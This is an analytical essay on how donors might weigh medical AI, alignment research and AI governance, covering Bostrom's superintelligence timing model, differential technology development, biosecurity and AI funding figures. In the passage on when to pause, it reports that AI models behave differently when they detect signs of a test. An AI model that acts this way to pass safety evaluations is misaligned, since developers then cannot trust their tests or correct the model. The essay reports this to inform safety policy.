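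These are sensible reasons for Critch to choose health care, though some of them apply only to him. A graduate with no record of forecasting can't assume they share his talent for it. Neglectedness alone is also not enough, since a problem may have few people working on it because nobody has found a way to make progress.

### Whether health companies can change an economy

KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* puts American health care at roughly $5 trillion a year, or 18% of the economy. An industry that large already has plenty of money and lobbyists. A start-up with $500 million in revenue would add 0.01% to that total, so its influence would have to come from other companies copying it.

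Critch thinks a single product can have that kind of influence. His example is ChatGPT, which he believes did far more to raise awareness of AGI than all earlier policy reports. He is probably right, but a product's effects can differ from what its makers hoped, and ChatGPT also encouraged companies to race.

Critch posted his argument on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, and several readers objected. One asked how people could keep laws in their favour once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't. He wrote that humans must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, and that they still have some in health care because they are the final customers.

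But customers have power only while they have money, and people pay for health care out of wages, taxes and savings. If machines took over most jobs and a few owners kept the profits, hospitals would lose customers just when Critch's argument relies on hospitals being strong. A large health industry is mainly a result of people's economic power, so expanding it may do little to preserve that power.

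Another reader argued that machines can multiply so quickly that anything specifically human would soon be a tiny part of the economy. Suppose health care grows by 3% a year and everything else by 30%. After ten years, health care's share would have fallen from 18% to about 2%, even though patients received a third more care.

A group with a small share of the economy can still protect its interests. Farmers in rich countries have kept generous subsidies although farming is a very small part of those economies. But they did so largely through votes, which count only if political institutions remain under human control. Critch's plan therefore depends on governance succeeding too.

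One reader doubted that a small minority could lead everyone else to extinction. Most people with money and power would strongly oppose it, so the hard part may be getting them to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it. If so, AI tools that improve public reasoning might help more than AI tools for patients.

Health companies could also become dependent on the AI industry. Montori (2025) warns that large technology companies are becoming an "unavoidable mediator of medical services". Penda's advice tool, for instance, ran on an OpenAI model. If most medical AI works this way, its growth may give AI companies more influence over health care, which is close to the opposite of what Critch wants.

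A later commenter on the post wrote that they did not believe the theory at the time and still don't. Their doubt seems fair, because Critch offers no evidence that health businesses can steer an economy, though his company may be well worth running for its patients' sake. It would help to know whether health companies lobby for human involvement when replacing their own staff with AI would save them money.

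### Building protection before danger

Differential technological development is a more general way to combine progress with safety. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his book *Superintelligence*, and *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed it for research funders and governments. The paper's model is climate change, where low-emission energy can prevent much of the damage if it arrives early.

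The order in which technologies are invented matters. A vaccine can prevent a pandemic if it is ready a year before a new virus spreads, but can only shorten one if it arrives a year later. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest advancing defensive technologies, such as vaccines, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger, such as solar panels in place of coal. They also include safety technologies, such as alignment research, which make a risky technology less risky.

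The approach works only if people can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Both are especially difficult for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can advance its medical abilities and be sure that its dangerous ones won't advance too. Choosing which applications of the model to prioritize is easier.

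In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for technologies that make defence easier than attack, on the condition that they do not give more power to a central authority, which might itself become the danger. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He also rejects slowing all technology down, arguing that this delays enormous benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead.

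The idea inspired the incubator Entrepreneur First to start a programme for new companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*.

Buterin thinks that what helps people survive often also helps them live better. Cheap medical imaging, for example, could help doctors treat both cancer and the lasting effects of a virus. Some of the connections he draws are much more speculative, such as his suggestion that clearing persistent viruses from the body may be key to solving ageing.

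*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defence because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such weapons and an independent 90% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all five would be only 59%. But raising one of those chances from 50% to 90% would have lifted the total from 33% to 59%. A defence can therefore be well worth developing even if it doesn't make the world safe.

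Buterin takes more seriously the objection that dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, before anyone has built enough defences. His first answer is to hold the people who use, offer or develop AI liable. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI system takes over their equipment to cause a catastrophe. That would give everyone a reason to improve security, but it could punish victims. If OpenAI's agents had used Hugging Face's computers to cause a disaster, Hugging Face might have had to pay for part of the damage.

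If liability proved too weak, Vitalik Buterin would support creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. One possible method is to make large AI chips stop working unless three international bodies approve them every week. This is a demanding form of governance for someone so wary of central power, and it shows how much d/acc depends on having time.

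### Biosecurity as an example

Biosecurity, the effort to prevent and contain dangerous outbreaks, is probably the best example of work that serves several priorities. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. In his scenario, sewage monitoring has stopped two earlier threats, buildings filter their air, and pocket devices detect the virus. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

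A simple model shows why these measures work well together. The number of people that each sick person infects is

R = R₀ × (1 − f) × (1 − p × c)

where R₀ is the number without any measures, f is the share of transmission that filters stop, p is the share of people who follow the advice, and c is how much following it cuts transmission. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1.

Suppose R₀ is 3, filters stop half of transmission, and 60% of people follow advice that cuts transmission by 60%. Filters alone lower R to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. The advice alone lowers it to 1.92, so the outbreak grows faster than with filters. Together they lower it to 0.96, and the outbreak slowly dies out.

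Filters also help with a weakness of medical defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology because cures are slow to develop and a virus multiplies in the meantime. A filter can remove a virus before anyone has identified it. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba says that the OpenAI Foundation will prioritise such defences, which work without knowledge of the germ, as part of its wider resilience programme.

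The same filters can reduce ordinary infections every winter, so they are also a health measure, but they don't need AI. AI is more useful for spotting outbreaks early and designing vaccines. Rethink Priorities rated early outbreak detection highly in its review of health projects.

Vaccine design is also where this work could most easily cause harm. Zaremba acknowledges that tools that speed up biological research could make it easier to create harmful germs. An attacker could use the same open model that helps vaccine designers. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Candace S.Y. (2026) writes that how much a model helped an attacker would also depend on the attacker's expertise and intentions, access to laboratories and materials, and the safeguards in place. She recommends several layers of protection, with stricter duties for more capable tools.

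Research on dangerous germs can cause accidents, too. Buterin raises the possibility that government-funded research of this kind started the COVID-19 pandemic, though this remains disputed. Monitoring for outbreaks poses a different problem, because a government could use the same system to watch its critics.

A donor can avoid much of this danger by choosing carefully among biosecurity projects. Masks, filters and sewage monitoring would do little to help someone start a pandemic. A model that designs biological molecules might help a great deal, so its developers need good access controls before they release it. Differential technological development is a clear guide in cases like this.

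### Evidence that the priorities help each other

Critch argues that the more good people get from current AI, the less desperate they will be for superintelligence to solve their problems. Success in medicine might also make the public trust AI developers more, but a company could use that trust to resist regulation, or use the promise of future cures to justify moving faster. Critch provides no data for his claim, but a survey experiment could test it cheaply by telling half the participants about a successful medical tool and asking everyone whether AI companies should slow down.

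The medical trials offer a little indirect support. Penda's tool ran on an existing general model, and the Swedish breast screening trial used specialised software, so neither is a reason to rush towards superintelligence. Cheap medical use also does little to finance a race. At $0.04 per patient, a billion consultations would bring in $40 million, less than 0.1% of the total for a company with $50 billion in revenue. New drugs could be much more profitable, and forecasts like Amodei's are a stronger argument for speed.

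The claim that medical AI needs reliable models has better support. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* mentions lawsuits alleging that consumer AI tools led people to delay critical treatment or harm themselves. It adds that the United States has no nationally recognised baseline for validating medical AI, so each health system makes its own rules, which leaves hidden gaps. The allegations give hospitals a reason to be careful, though they don't show how often such harm occurs.

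At Penda, clinicians often ignored sound advice, which was a bigger obstacle than the AI's reliability. Reliability will matter more when nobody checks the AI's work. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays the legal scholar Michelle Mello's question of whether it is fair to blame a doctor for trusting an AI system that has been right 20 times in a row. If the system is wrong the next time, the doctor is the one who gets sued.

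Medicine may help alignment research less than alignment research helps medicine. A hospital's test of whether a model recommends the right dose would not reveal whether the model hides its mistakes when doing AI research. Critch's hope that consent and autonomy in health care will teach developers about alignment is plausible, but he does not cite a method that came from medical work and made a frontier model safer.

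Clear rules probably speed up adoption. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) lists clinicians' confidence, clarity about legal liability, and payment as conditions for wide use. The free-market Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) also calls regulatory uncertainty a significant barrier. These are informed opinions, and neither measures how much faster hospitals adopt AI once the rules are clear.

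Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it* (2026) cites an estimate that a hospital system may need $300,000 to $500,000 to vet one complex algorithm properly, more than many can afford. If 1,000 hospitals each spent $400,000 on the same tool, the total would be $400 million. If half of the work were identical at every hospital and a public body did it once, the total would fall to about $200 million.

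The rules that help clinics adopt AI are about medical testing, liability and payment. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law, does not specify who is responsible for a missed tumour at a hospital. A donor who funds lawyers to write frontier AI laws should not expect those laws to also speed up adoption in clinics.

### Complements still compete for money

A view that combines priorities is informative when someone can show that two activities achieve more together than separately, or that one activity serves two purposes. Penda found something like this when its tool changed little in the first month and the company added coaching. It also learned what to pay for next. Zaremba writes that alignment is only one part of the puzzle, which is true but doesn't help a donor decide whether the next million dollars should go to alignment research or to air filters.

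Even activities that depend on each other compete for that money. In the outbreak model, suppose $1 million could raise either the share of transmission that filters stop from 50% to 55%, or the share of people who follow the advice from 60% to 65%. Spending it on filters would lower R from 0.96 to about 0.86, while spending it on the advice would lower R to about 0.92. The donor should buy filters, even though the outbreak would grow if nobody followed the advice.

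The answer could change if someone else would pay for the filters. A school might buy them anyway to keep its pupils from catching flu, and then the donor's million would add little protection. The second benefit that makes filters look like a good combination is therefore also a reason to check whether they need a donor.

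## People alive now against future generations

A donor choosing between a medical project and alignment research has to decide whose lives count. A new treatment helps people who are ill today. Preventing human extinction would help them too, but it would also let a great many other people be born.

The *person-affecting view* counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. The *impersonal view* also counts the good of people whose existence depends on our choices. Switching from one view to the other can change how someone ranks the three priorities, even if their beliefs about AI stay the same. Nick Bostrom has worked out the consequences of both views, 23 years apart, and reached very different conclusions about how long humanity should wait for advanced technology.

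### Counting everyone who could ever live

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the galaxies around us, assuming 10¹³ stars with about 10 billion people around each. Every second of delay would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives, which seems like an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, starting 10 million years late would lose 1% of that time, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1% of it on average. He therefore concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

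The argument doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. If humanity could expect only another million years on Earth, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

On the impersonal view, medical deployment comes last unless it also makes a catastrophe less likely. Alignment research and governance come first, provided that they reduce the risk. This condition is easy to forget when the number of possible future people is so large, but a grant that doesn't reduce existential risk doesn't protect any of them.

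### Counting only people who exist

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the person-affecting view and works out when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is dangerous too. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

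He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that did what people intended would cure ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when

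(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Almost all of this comes from assuming a cure for ageing, which is much bolder than Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of medical progress in a decade. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Because people have 40 years left on average, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 dies each year. If the risk is now 20%, each person who dies during a delay loses an 80% chance of living another 1,400 years. A year's delay therefore loses an average of 28 years of life per person (0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400). Waiting also gives people one more year of ordinary life, so the net loss is 27 years. Each percentage point off the risk adds 14 years (1% of 1,400), so waiting is better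 if the risk falls by more than 27/14, or about 1.9 percentage points a year.

The general rule, which follows from the formulas in Bostrom's appendix, is to wait as long as

yearly fall in risk > m₀(1 − P) − m₁

where P is the current risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400).

If research cuts a 20% risk by a tenth each year, the risk at first falls by just over two percentage points a year, so waiting is barely worthwhile. The best launch date is eight months away, when the risk is still almost 19%. If research halves the risk every year, the best launch date is 2.6 years away, when the risk is about 3%. The best wait is longest when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. For example, a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting 9.4 years.

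These waits are probably too short, even for someone who accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions. He assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. If the rule uses 0.75% instead, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by at least about 0.5 percentage points a year. In the first example, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly ten years.

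Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his specific numbers, and this is a good reason to follow his advice. But he is still right that someone who cares only about existing people shouldn't wait until superintelligence is almost perfectly safe, because too many of those people would die first.

### Discounting, quality of life and age

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the value of a life is roughly

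1 / (death rate + discount rate)

so 40 expected years count as about 18 and 1,400 as about 33. The highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. In the example where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years. The startling 97% figure therefore depends on caring as much about a year of life in the 31st century as about next year.

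A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If it were twice as good as life today, the 44% would rise to 72%, and in the 20% example Bostrom's best choice would be to launch immediately. The effect levels off because once the future is attractive enough, the main concern is surviving to see it. If life after the launch were much better than that, discounting would even favour an earlier launch, since impatient people would want that life sooner.

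Most people also dislike large gambles with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. When Bostrom adds moderate risk aversion to the discounting and the better life, the best wait in the 20% example becomes 1.1 years.

Age matters more than any of these refinements. Under the waiting rule, a person with ten years left should accept a delay only while a 20% risk is falling by about 8 percentage points a year, whereas a person with 60 years left should accept one if the risk is falling by 1.3 points a year. Bostrom infers that policies that give extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier launch, since old, ill or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

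Bostrom's argument for speed holds only if people alive now get the treatments. A few people might keep the benefits of a risk that everybody would share. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else gained anything, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Even the argument for speed therefore depends on governance to make sure that the cure for ageing reaches people who aren't rich, such as patients at a clinic in Nairobi.

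### When to pause

The calculations so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate, which Bostrom doubts. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AI with general human-level abilities exists, when they can test the real system and use it to help with the research. He expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months after that, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then a long slowdown as the remaining problems get harder.

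A pause therefore does the most good after developers have built such a system and before they put it to wide use. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, it is even worth hurrying to build the system so that the period of fast safety progress starts sooner.

He also prefers basing the launch date on evidence to fixing it in advance. Developers would launch early if a system kept passing safety tests and wait if it kept failing. That is sensible if the tests are informative, but OpenAI's models already behave differently when they detect signs of a test. If a system passed only because it detected the tests, developers would launch early when they should wait.

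The advice to hurry is riskier than the advice to pause, because a developer that has hurried may not be able to stop. Bostrom estimates that the leading company is a few months ahead of its rivals. It would lose that lead if it paused for a year, so the pause would probably need an agreement among rivals. Amodei seeks such an agreement through his proposal to pace development.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development, a shift towards military projects, and a build-up of computing power that makes progress more sudden when the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

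### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think that disclaimer is enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, he complains that Bostrom chose to publish the analysis that favours speed and left the one about future generations for later, when it may be too late. He worries that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally.

Häggström also doubts that Bostrom has described what existing people want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

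Readers made similar objections when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on LessWrong. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible combination of views, so it's worth finding out what it implies. On consent, he said that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want an analysis of the risks.

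This reply is fair, but it answers only part of the objection. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a launch of superintelligence, so the people who decided to launch it would be choosing for everyone else.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk of doom could also stand for the share of people who die. One reader noticed that a 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the remaining 3% get 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could rebuild. The reader argued that if the second option is monstrous, the first must be worse.

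Bostrom answered that he meant the 97% figure to show only when life expectancy goes up, not that such a risk is acceptable, although his paper lists it under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk". His simplest formula leaves out fairness and people's dislike of gambles. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology progress, even with the same expected number of deaths, and that the killing would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

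He is right about what the formula can show. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is less convincing, because a developer that launches a system with a known 97% chance of killing everyone is doing much more than letting technology progress. The comparison is also much weaker when the risk is low. People accept a small chance of death in many medical treatments, and few would object to superintelligence on these grounds if the risk were one in a million.

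Perhaps the most useful criticism came from another reader, who rebuilt Bostrom's first model with one change, assuming that existing people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The change delayed every launch date in Bostrom's main table by at least four years.

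Future generations can affect this choice even if people care about them only a little. Some readers doubted that most people care much about the distant future, and pointed to low birth rates and weak climate policy. Others replied that climate rules are made with many decades ahead in mind, and that governments expect their nuclear waste policies to contain the waste for hundreds of years. Even the doubters accepted that people have some concern for humanity's future. If that concern is worth a tenth of a very long life, waiting several years or more becomes better than launching early.

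### Why the cost of delay does not support medical AI

If advanced AI would cure ageing, any delay in developing it would cause deaths, which is a reason to reach it sooner. People often cite the 170,000 daily deaths as a reason to fund medical AI first, since AI could cure the diseases responsible. But paying for medical uses of today's AI would do little to bring advanced AI closer, so the deaths caused by delay don't support that choice.

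Penda's advice tool may help some patients in Nairobi, and a donor can judge it by how many recover and what it costs. But superintelligence would not arrive any later if Penda had never built the tool, so a donor can't count the 1,400-year lives in Bostrom's calculation among its benefits.

Medical progress weakens the case for hurrying. If better medicine raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 50, the yearly death rate in Bostrom's rule would fall from 2.5% to 2%. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, waiting would then be worthwhile if the risk fell by at least 1.5 percentage points a year, compared with 1.9 before. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for 50 years, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

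Someone who fears AI catastrophe therefore has a further reason to fund research on ageing, because people who live longer would lose less by waiting for safer AI. Bostrom agrees that such research would make it best to wait longer, though he warns that new treatments take a long time to get through trials and reach most of the world.

The person-affecting view supports medical deployment most strongly for people who doubt that AI will soon cure ageing. In 2003 Bostrom noted that without radical life extension, existing people would lose about 40 years each to extinction, a terrible disaster but one of roughly the same order as poverty and disease. Today, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, or as many people as die from ordinary causes in 16 months. But a donor who can't find a project likely to reduce the risk may well do more for existing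 people by paying for tuberculosis screening.

### Whether faster progress makes humanity safer

Bostrom treats speed as dangerous because it leaves less time for safety research. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can make humanity safer in the long run, so even people who care only about survival could have reason to favor it.

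Their argument is easiest to see when the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a period in which it can engineer deadly viruses but can't yet stop them, and the risk of extinction is 1% a year. If the period lasts 100 years, the chance of surviving it is about 37%. If all technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 61%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because a constant risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

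Trammell and Aschenbrenner also think that richer societies will pay more for safety, because an extra dollar of spending matters less to people who already have plenty, and they have more to lose if they die. Risk may therefore rise at first, as dangerous technologies appear, and fall later, as people spend more on protection. In one of their examples, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that by 0.7 percentage points. This gain is enormous on the impersonal view but fairly small for people alive today.

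The result changes when the danger comes from *introducing* a technology, such as launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone. If developing technology twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total risk stays the same, since the dangerous period lasts half as long. If it triples the yearly risk, the total rises by half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that in such cases faster progress can either raise or lower the total risk.

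They also assume that protective and dangerous technologies speed up together. If only the dangerous ones do, faster progress can make things much worse, and in one of their examples it reduces the chance of survival to zero. The situation is roughly the same when an AI company builds more capable models sooner while alignment research continues at its old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because regulation is one of the main ways richer societies become safer. Their work is a good reason to reject permanent stagnation, but not a reason for donors to speed up AI.

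### Whether survival is all that matters

Someone who cares about future generations might conclude that only existential risk deserves money. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, disputes this. An action can also improve the long-term future by making it better if humanity survives. The total effect of an action is

(Pₐ − P₀) × V₀ + Pₐ × (Vₐ − V₀)

where P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and V is how good the future would be in that case. The subscript *a* stands for taking the action and 0 for doing nothing useful.

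Forethought gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioweapons from 1% to zero, but would also be somewhat authoritarian and make the future 5% worse for as long as civilisation lasts. If the future without this government has a value of 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and making the future worse subtracts 0.05. Anyone who considered only existential risk would create the government and leave the future 4% worse in expectation.

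Bostrom suggested that a focus on existential risk makes sense if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. Forethought doubts that they divide this way. A dictator with permanent control might create a society of almost any quality. Groups with different values might also split the resources of space, so that some parts of the future went well and others badly.

The world government example depends heavily on the assumption that the government would be permanent. Extinction certainly lasts, but governments usually change or collapse within a few centuries. If the authoritarian government had only a one in ten chance of enduring, its expected loss would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and creating it would be the better choice. Forethought replies that advanced AI could make values and institutions far more durable than before. This is plausible, since an army of obedient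 machines would not refuse orders or grow old, but nobody can estimate the probability with much confidence.

If Forethought is right, governance should gain the most priority. Alignment research could let people control powerful AI without determining who has that control. Forethought suggests spreading power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, making major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning claims to resources in space. These measures could be valuable even if they don't prevent extinction. Medical deployment should gain little priority, because curing a patient rarely affects how societies govern themselves centuries later.

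### Why both views favour faster alignment research

The two views disagree mainly about how long to wait, because the waiting rule weighs a different harm under each. On the person-affecting view, the harm of waiting is that individuals die, while on the impersonal view it is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, might destroy humanity first. In any given year, such a catastrophe is much less likely than a given person's death, so the impersonal view allows a much longer wait. Bostrom notes that a 2021 model by Binder balances these risks in a similar way.

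Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would end it. If the launch itself starts with a 20% risk, the best waits are as follows, using Bostrom's death rate for existing people:

| Yearly cut in the AI risk | Whose lives count | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | Existing people | 8 months | 19% |
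| One tenth | Future generations too | 29 years | 0.9% |
| One half | Existing people | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| One half | Future generations too | 7 years | 0.1% |

Faster research makes the launch safer on both views. Halving the risk each year, rather than cutting it by a tenth, adds about 150 years to existing people's life expectancy if Bostrom's other assumptions hold. For future generations, the same change lowers the risk at launch from 0.9% to 0.1%.

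Faster research also narrows the gap between the two views on when to launch, from 28 years to less than five. If research is slow, people who hold different views would fight bitterly over any pause, but fast research leaves them far more room to compromise.

All this assumes that the research speeds up safety work more than it speeds up dangerous systems. But a donor torn between the two moral views can fund alignment research without choosing between them. It is more important to find out whether the money would speed up the research at all.

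## Where the money already goes and what more would add

Another million dollars speeds up research only if it pays for work that would not have happened anyway, and only if someone capable is available to do it. Even a field with very little money can be a poor place to give, because the donation may raise salaries without producing more research, or pay for something an AI company was about to do itself.

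### What companies and donors have disclosed

A fair comparison would need a total for each of the three priorities, counted in the same way. This is difficult because some spending serves more than one purpose, and medical spending covers very different things. When OpenAI trains a model not to lie about its work, it is both doing alignment research and improving a product, and outsiders have no good way to divide the cost. A hospital that buys software to write up doctors' notes is using AI in medicine, but a donor would learn little about spending on the search for new drugs from a total that includes such purchases.

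Individual sums are easier to find. Takeda paid $4 billion for a single drug, zasocitinib. According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal rights, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where donations do the most good. That is roughly $650 million a year, and AI safety received only part of it.

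Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems more capable than people.

AI companies spend on a different scale. BusinessToday's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic has committed to more than $70 billion of computing over 12 months. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites an estimate from unnamed sources that OpenAI will spend $45 billion more cash this year than it takes in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that OpenAI has also promised help in kind for cyberdefence.

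| Priority | Amount | Year | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical deployment | $4 billion | 2022 | Price of one drug | Gardner |
| Medical deployment | Over $125 million | 2026 | OpenAI Foundation's first grants for health data | Mahajan and Trefethen |
| Alignment research | $1.95 million | 2024 | Two grants from OpenAI's nonprofit | Observer |
| Governance, in part | $200 million | By October 2026 | Anthropic's commitment to study and address AI's effects on jobs | Anthropic |
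| Several | Over $8 billion | 2014–2026 | All of Coefficient Giving's causes | KSL |
| Several | $1 billion | 2026 | OpenAI Foundation grants approved in eight months | IT之家 |
| Cyber defence | $1 billion | 2026 | OpenAI's subsidised tools, training and support | The Straits Times |
| All AI work at Anthropic | Over $70 billion | 12 months from late 2026 | Computing purchases and leases | BusinessToday |
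| All AI work at OpenAI | $45 billion | 2026 | Expected net cash spending | CNA |

None of these figures is a total for its field, so dividing one by another would be misleading. Takeda's $4 billion bought the rights to a drug, not a year of research. The $1.95 million leaves out spending on alignment research inside AI companies, which is probably much larger. The table also omits government spending, and this understates medicine most because governments pay for a great deal of medical research.

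Governance spending is especially hard to count. Much of Anthropic's $200 million may go to labour market research that never leads to a law. Anthropic has also given money to Public First Action, which the company describes as one way to draw attention to the debate over AI policy. Some people would count that as governance work and others as corporate political spending.

Medicine clearly has far more money than alignment research or governance, since the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health alone. The figures are too limited to tell which of the other two has less.

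### Staff and computing power

Besides salaries, alignment researchers need computing power and access to frontier models, and AI companies control most of the computing power and the access. If Anthropic spent 1% of its $70 billion on safety research, that would be $700 million, more than five times what the OpenAI Foundation has announced for health data. The $70 billion also has to pay for developing new models and serving customers, so Anthropic would notice the loss of 1%. But a donor who persuaded the company to do this might achieve more than most grants.

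Staffing decisions matter in the same way. Anthropic is moving 100 or more people to safety and related work. At the $1,200 a day it paid human researchers in its study, they would cost at least $30 million over 250 working days. They may also be able to study unreleased models, which a university laboratory can't do without the company's permission.

Help in kind is worth less than money when the recipient would have spent the money on something else. OpenAI's $1 billion for cyber defence consists of subsidised access to its tools, plus training and technical support. The first recipients are mainly American water utilities, electricity grids, local governments and similar organisations. If OpenAI values the subsidy at its usual prices, providing the help may cost it much less than $1 billion. A small water utility may also have nobody with time to learn the tools, although the training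 should help, as coaching did at Penda.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The nonprofit behind OpenAI grew from a very small charity to a very large one in a year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit business. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million.

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured and confirmed its nonprofit foundation's stake of about 26% in the company. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

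Its giving changed much more slowly. The filing shows about $41 million in grants for 2025, and Observer reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community nonprofits that year. If both figures are right, the foundation gave almost nothing to medical research or model safety in the year it became rich.

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation made its largest promise, $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", its name for work on the problems that more capable AI creates. It set no deadline. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that he expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in those two programmes, as well as in jobs and community projects. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家. At $1 billion a year, spending the $25 billion would take at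 least 25 years.

Some of the best-documented grants are for health data. The University of North Carolina's cancer centre received $40 million, nearly a third of the $125 million (ABC7 Los Angeles, *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research*, 2026). A personalised cancer vaccine trains the immune system to attack targets on the surface of a patient's tumour. Researchers mostly predict those targets from the tumour's genes, because measuring them directly is difficult and expensive. The university will measure them across hundreds of tumours, check how strongly patients' immune systems respond, and publish the data.

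Another grant supports CTD Commons, which will try to obtain the regulatory files of failed drugs. These files contain animal safety tests, manufacturing details and letters from the FDA that companies rarely publish, since they gain little by helping rivals avoid the same mistakes. The grant is partly a test of whether companies will hand the files over. If they do, other researchers may avoid repeating experiments that have already failed.

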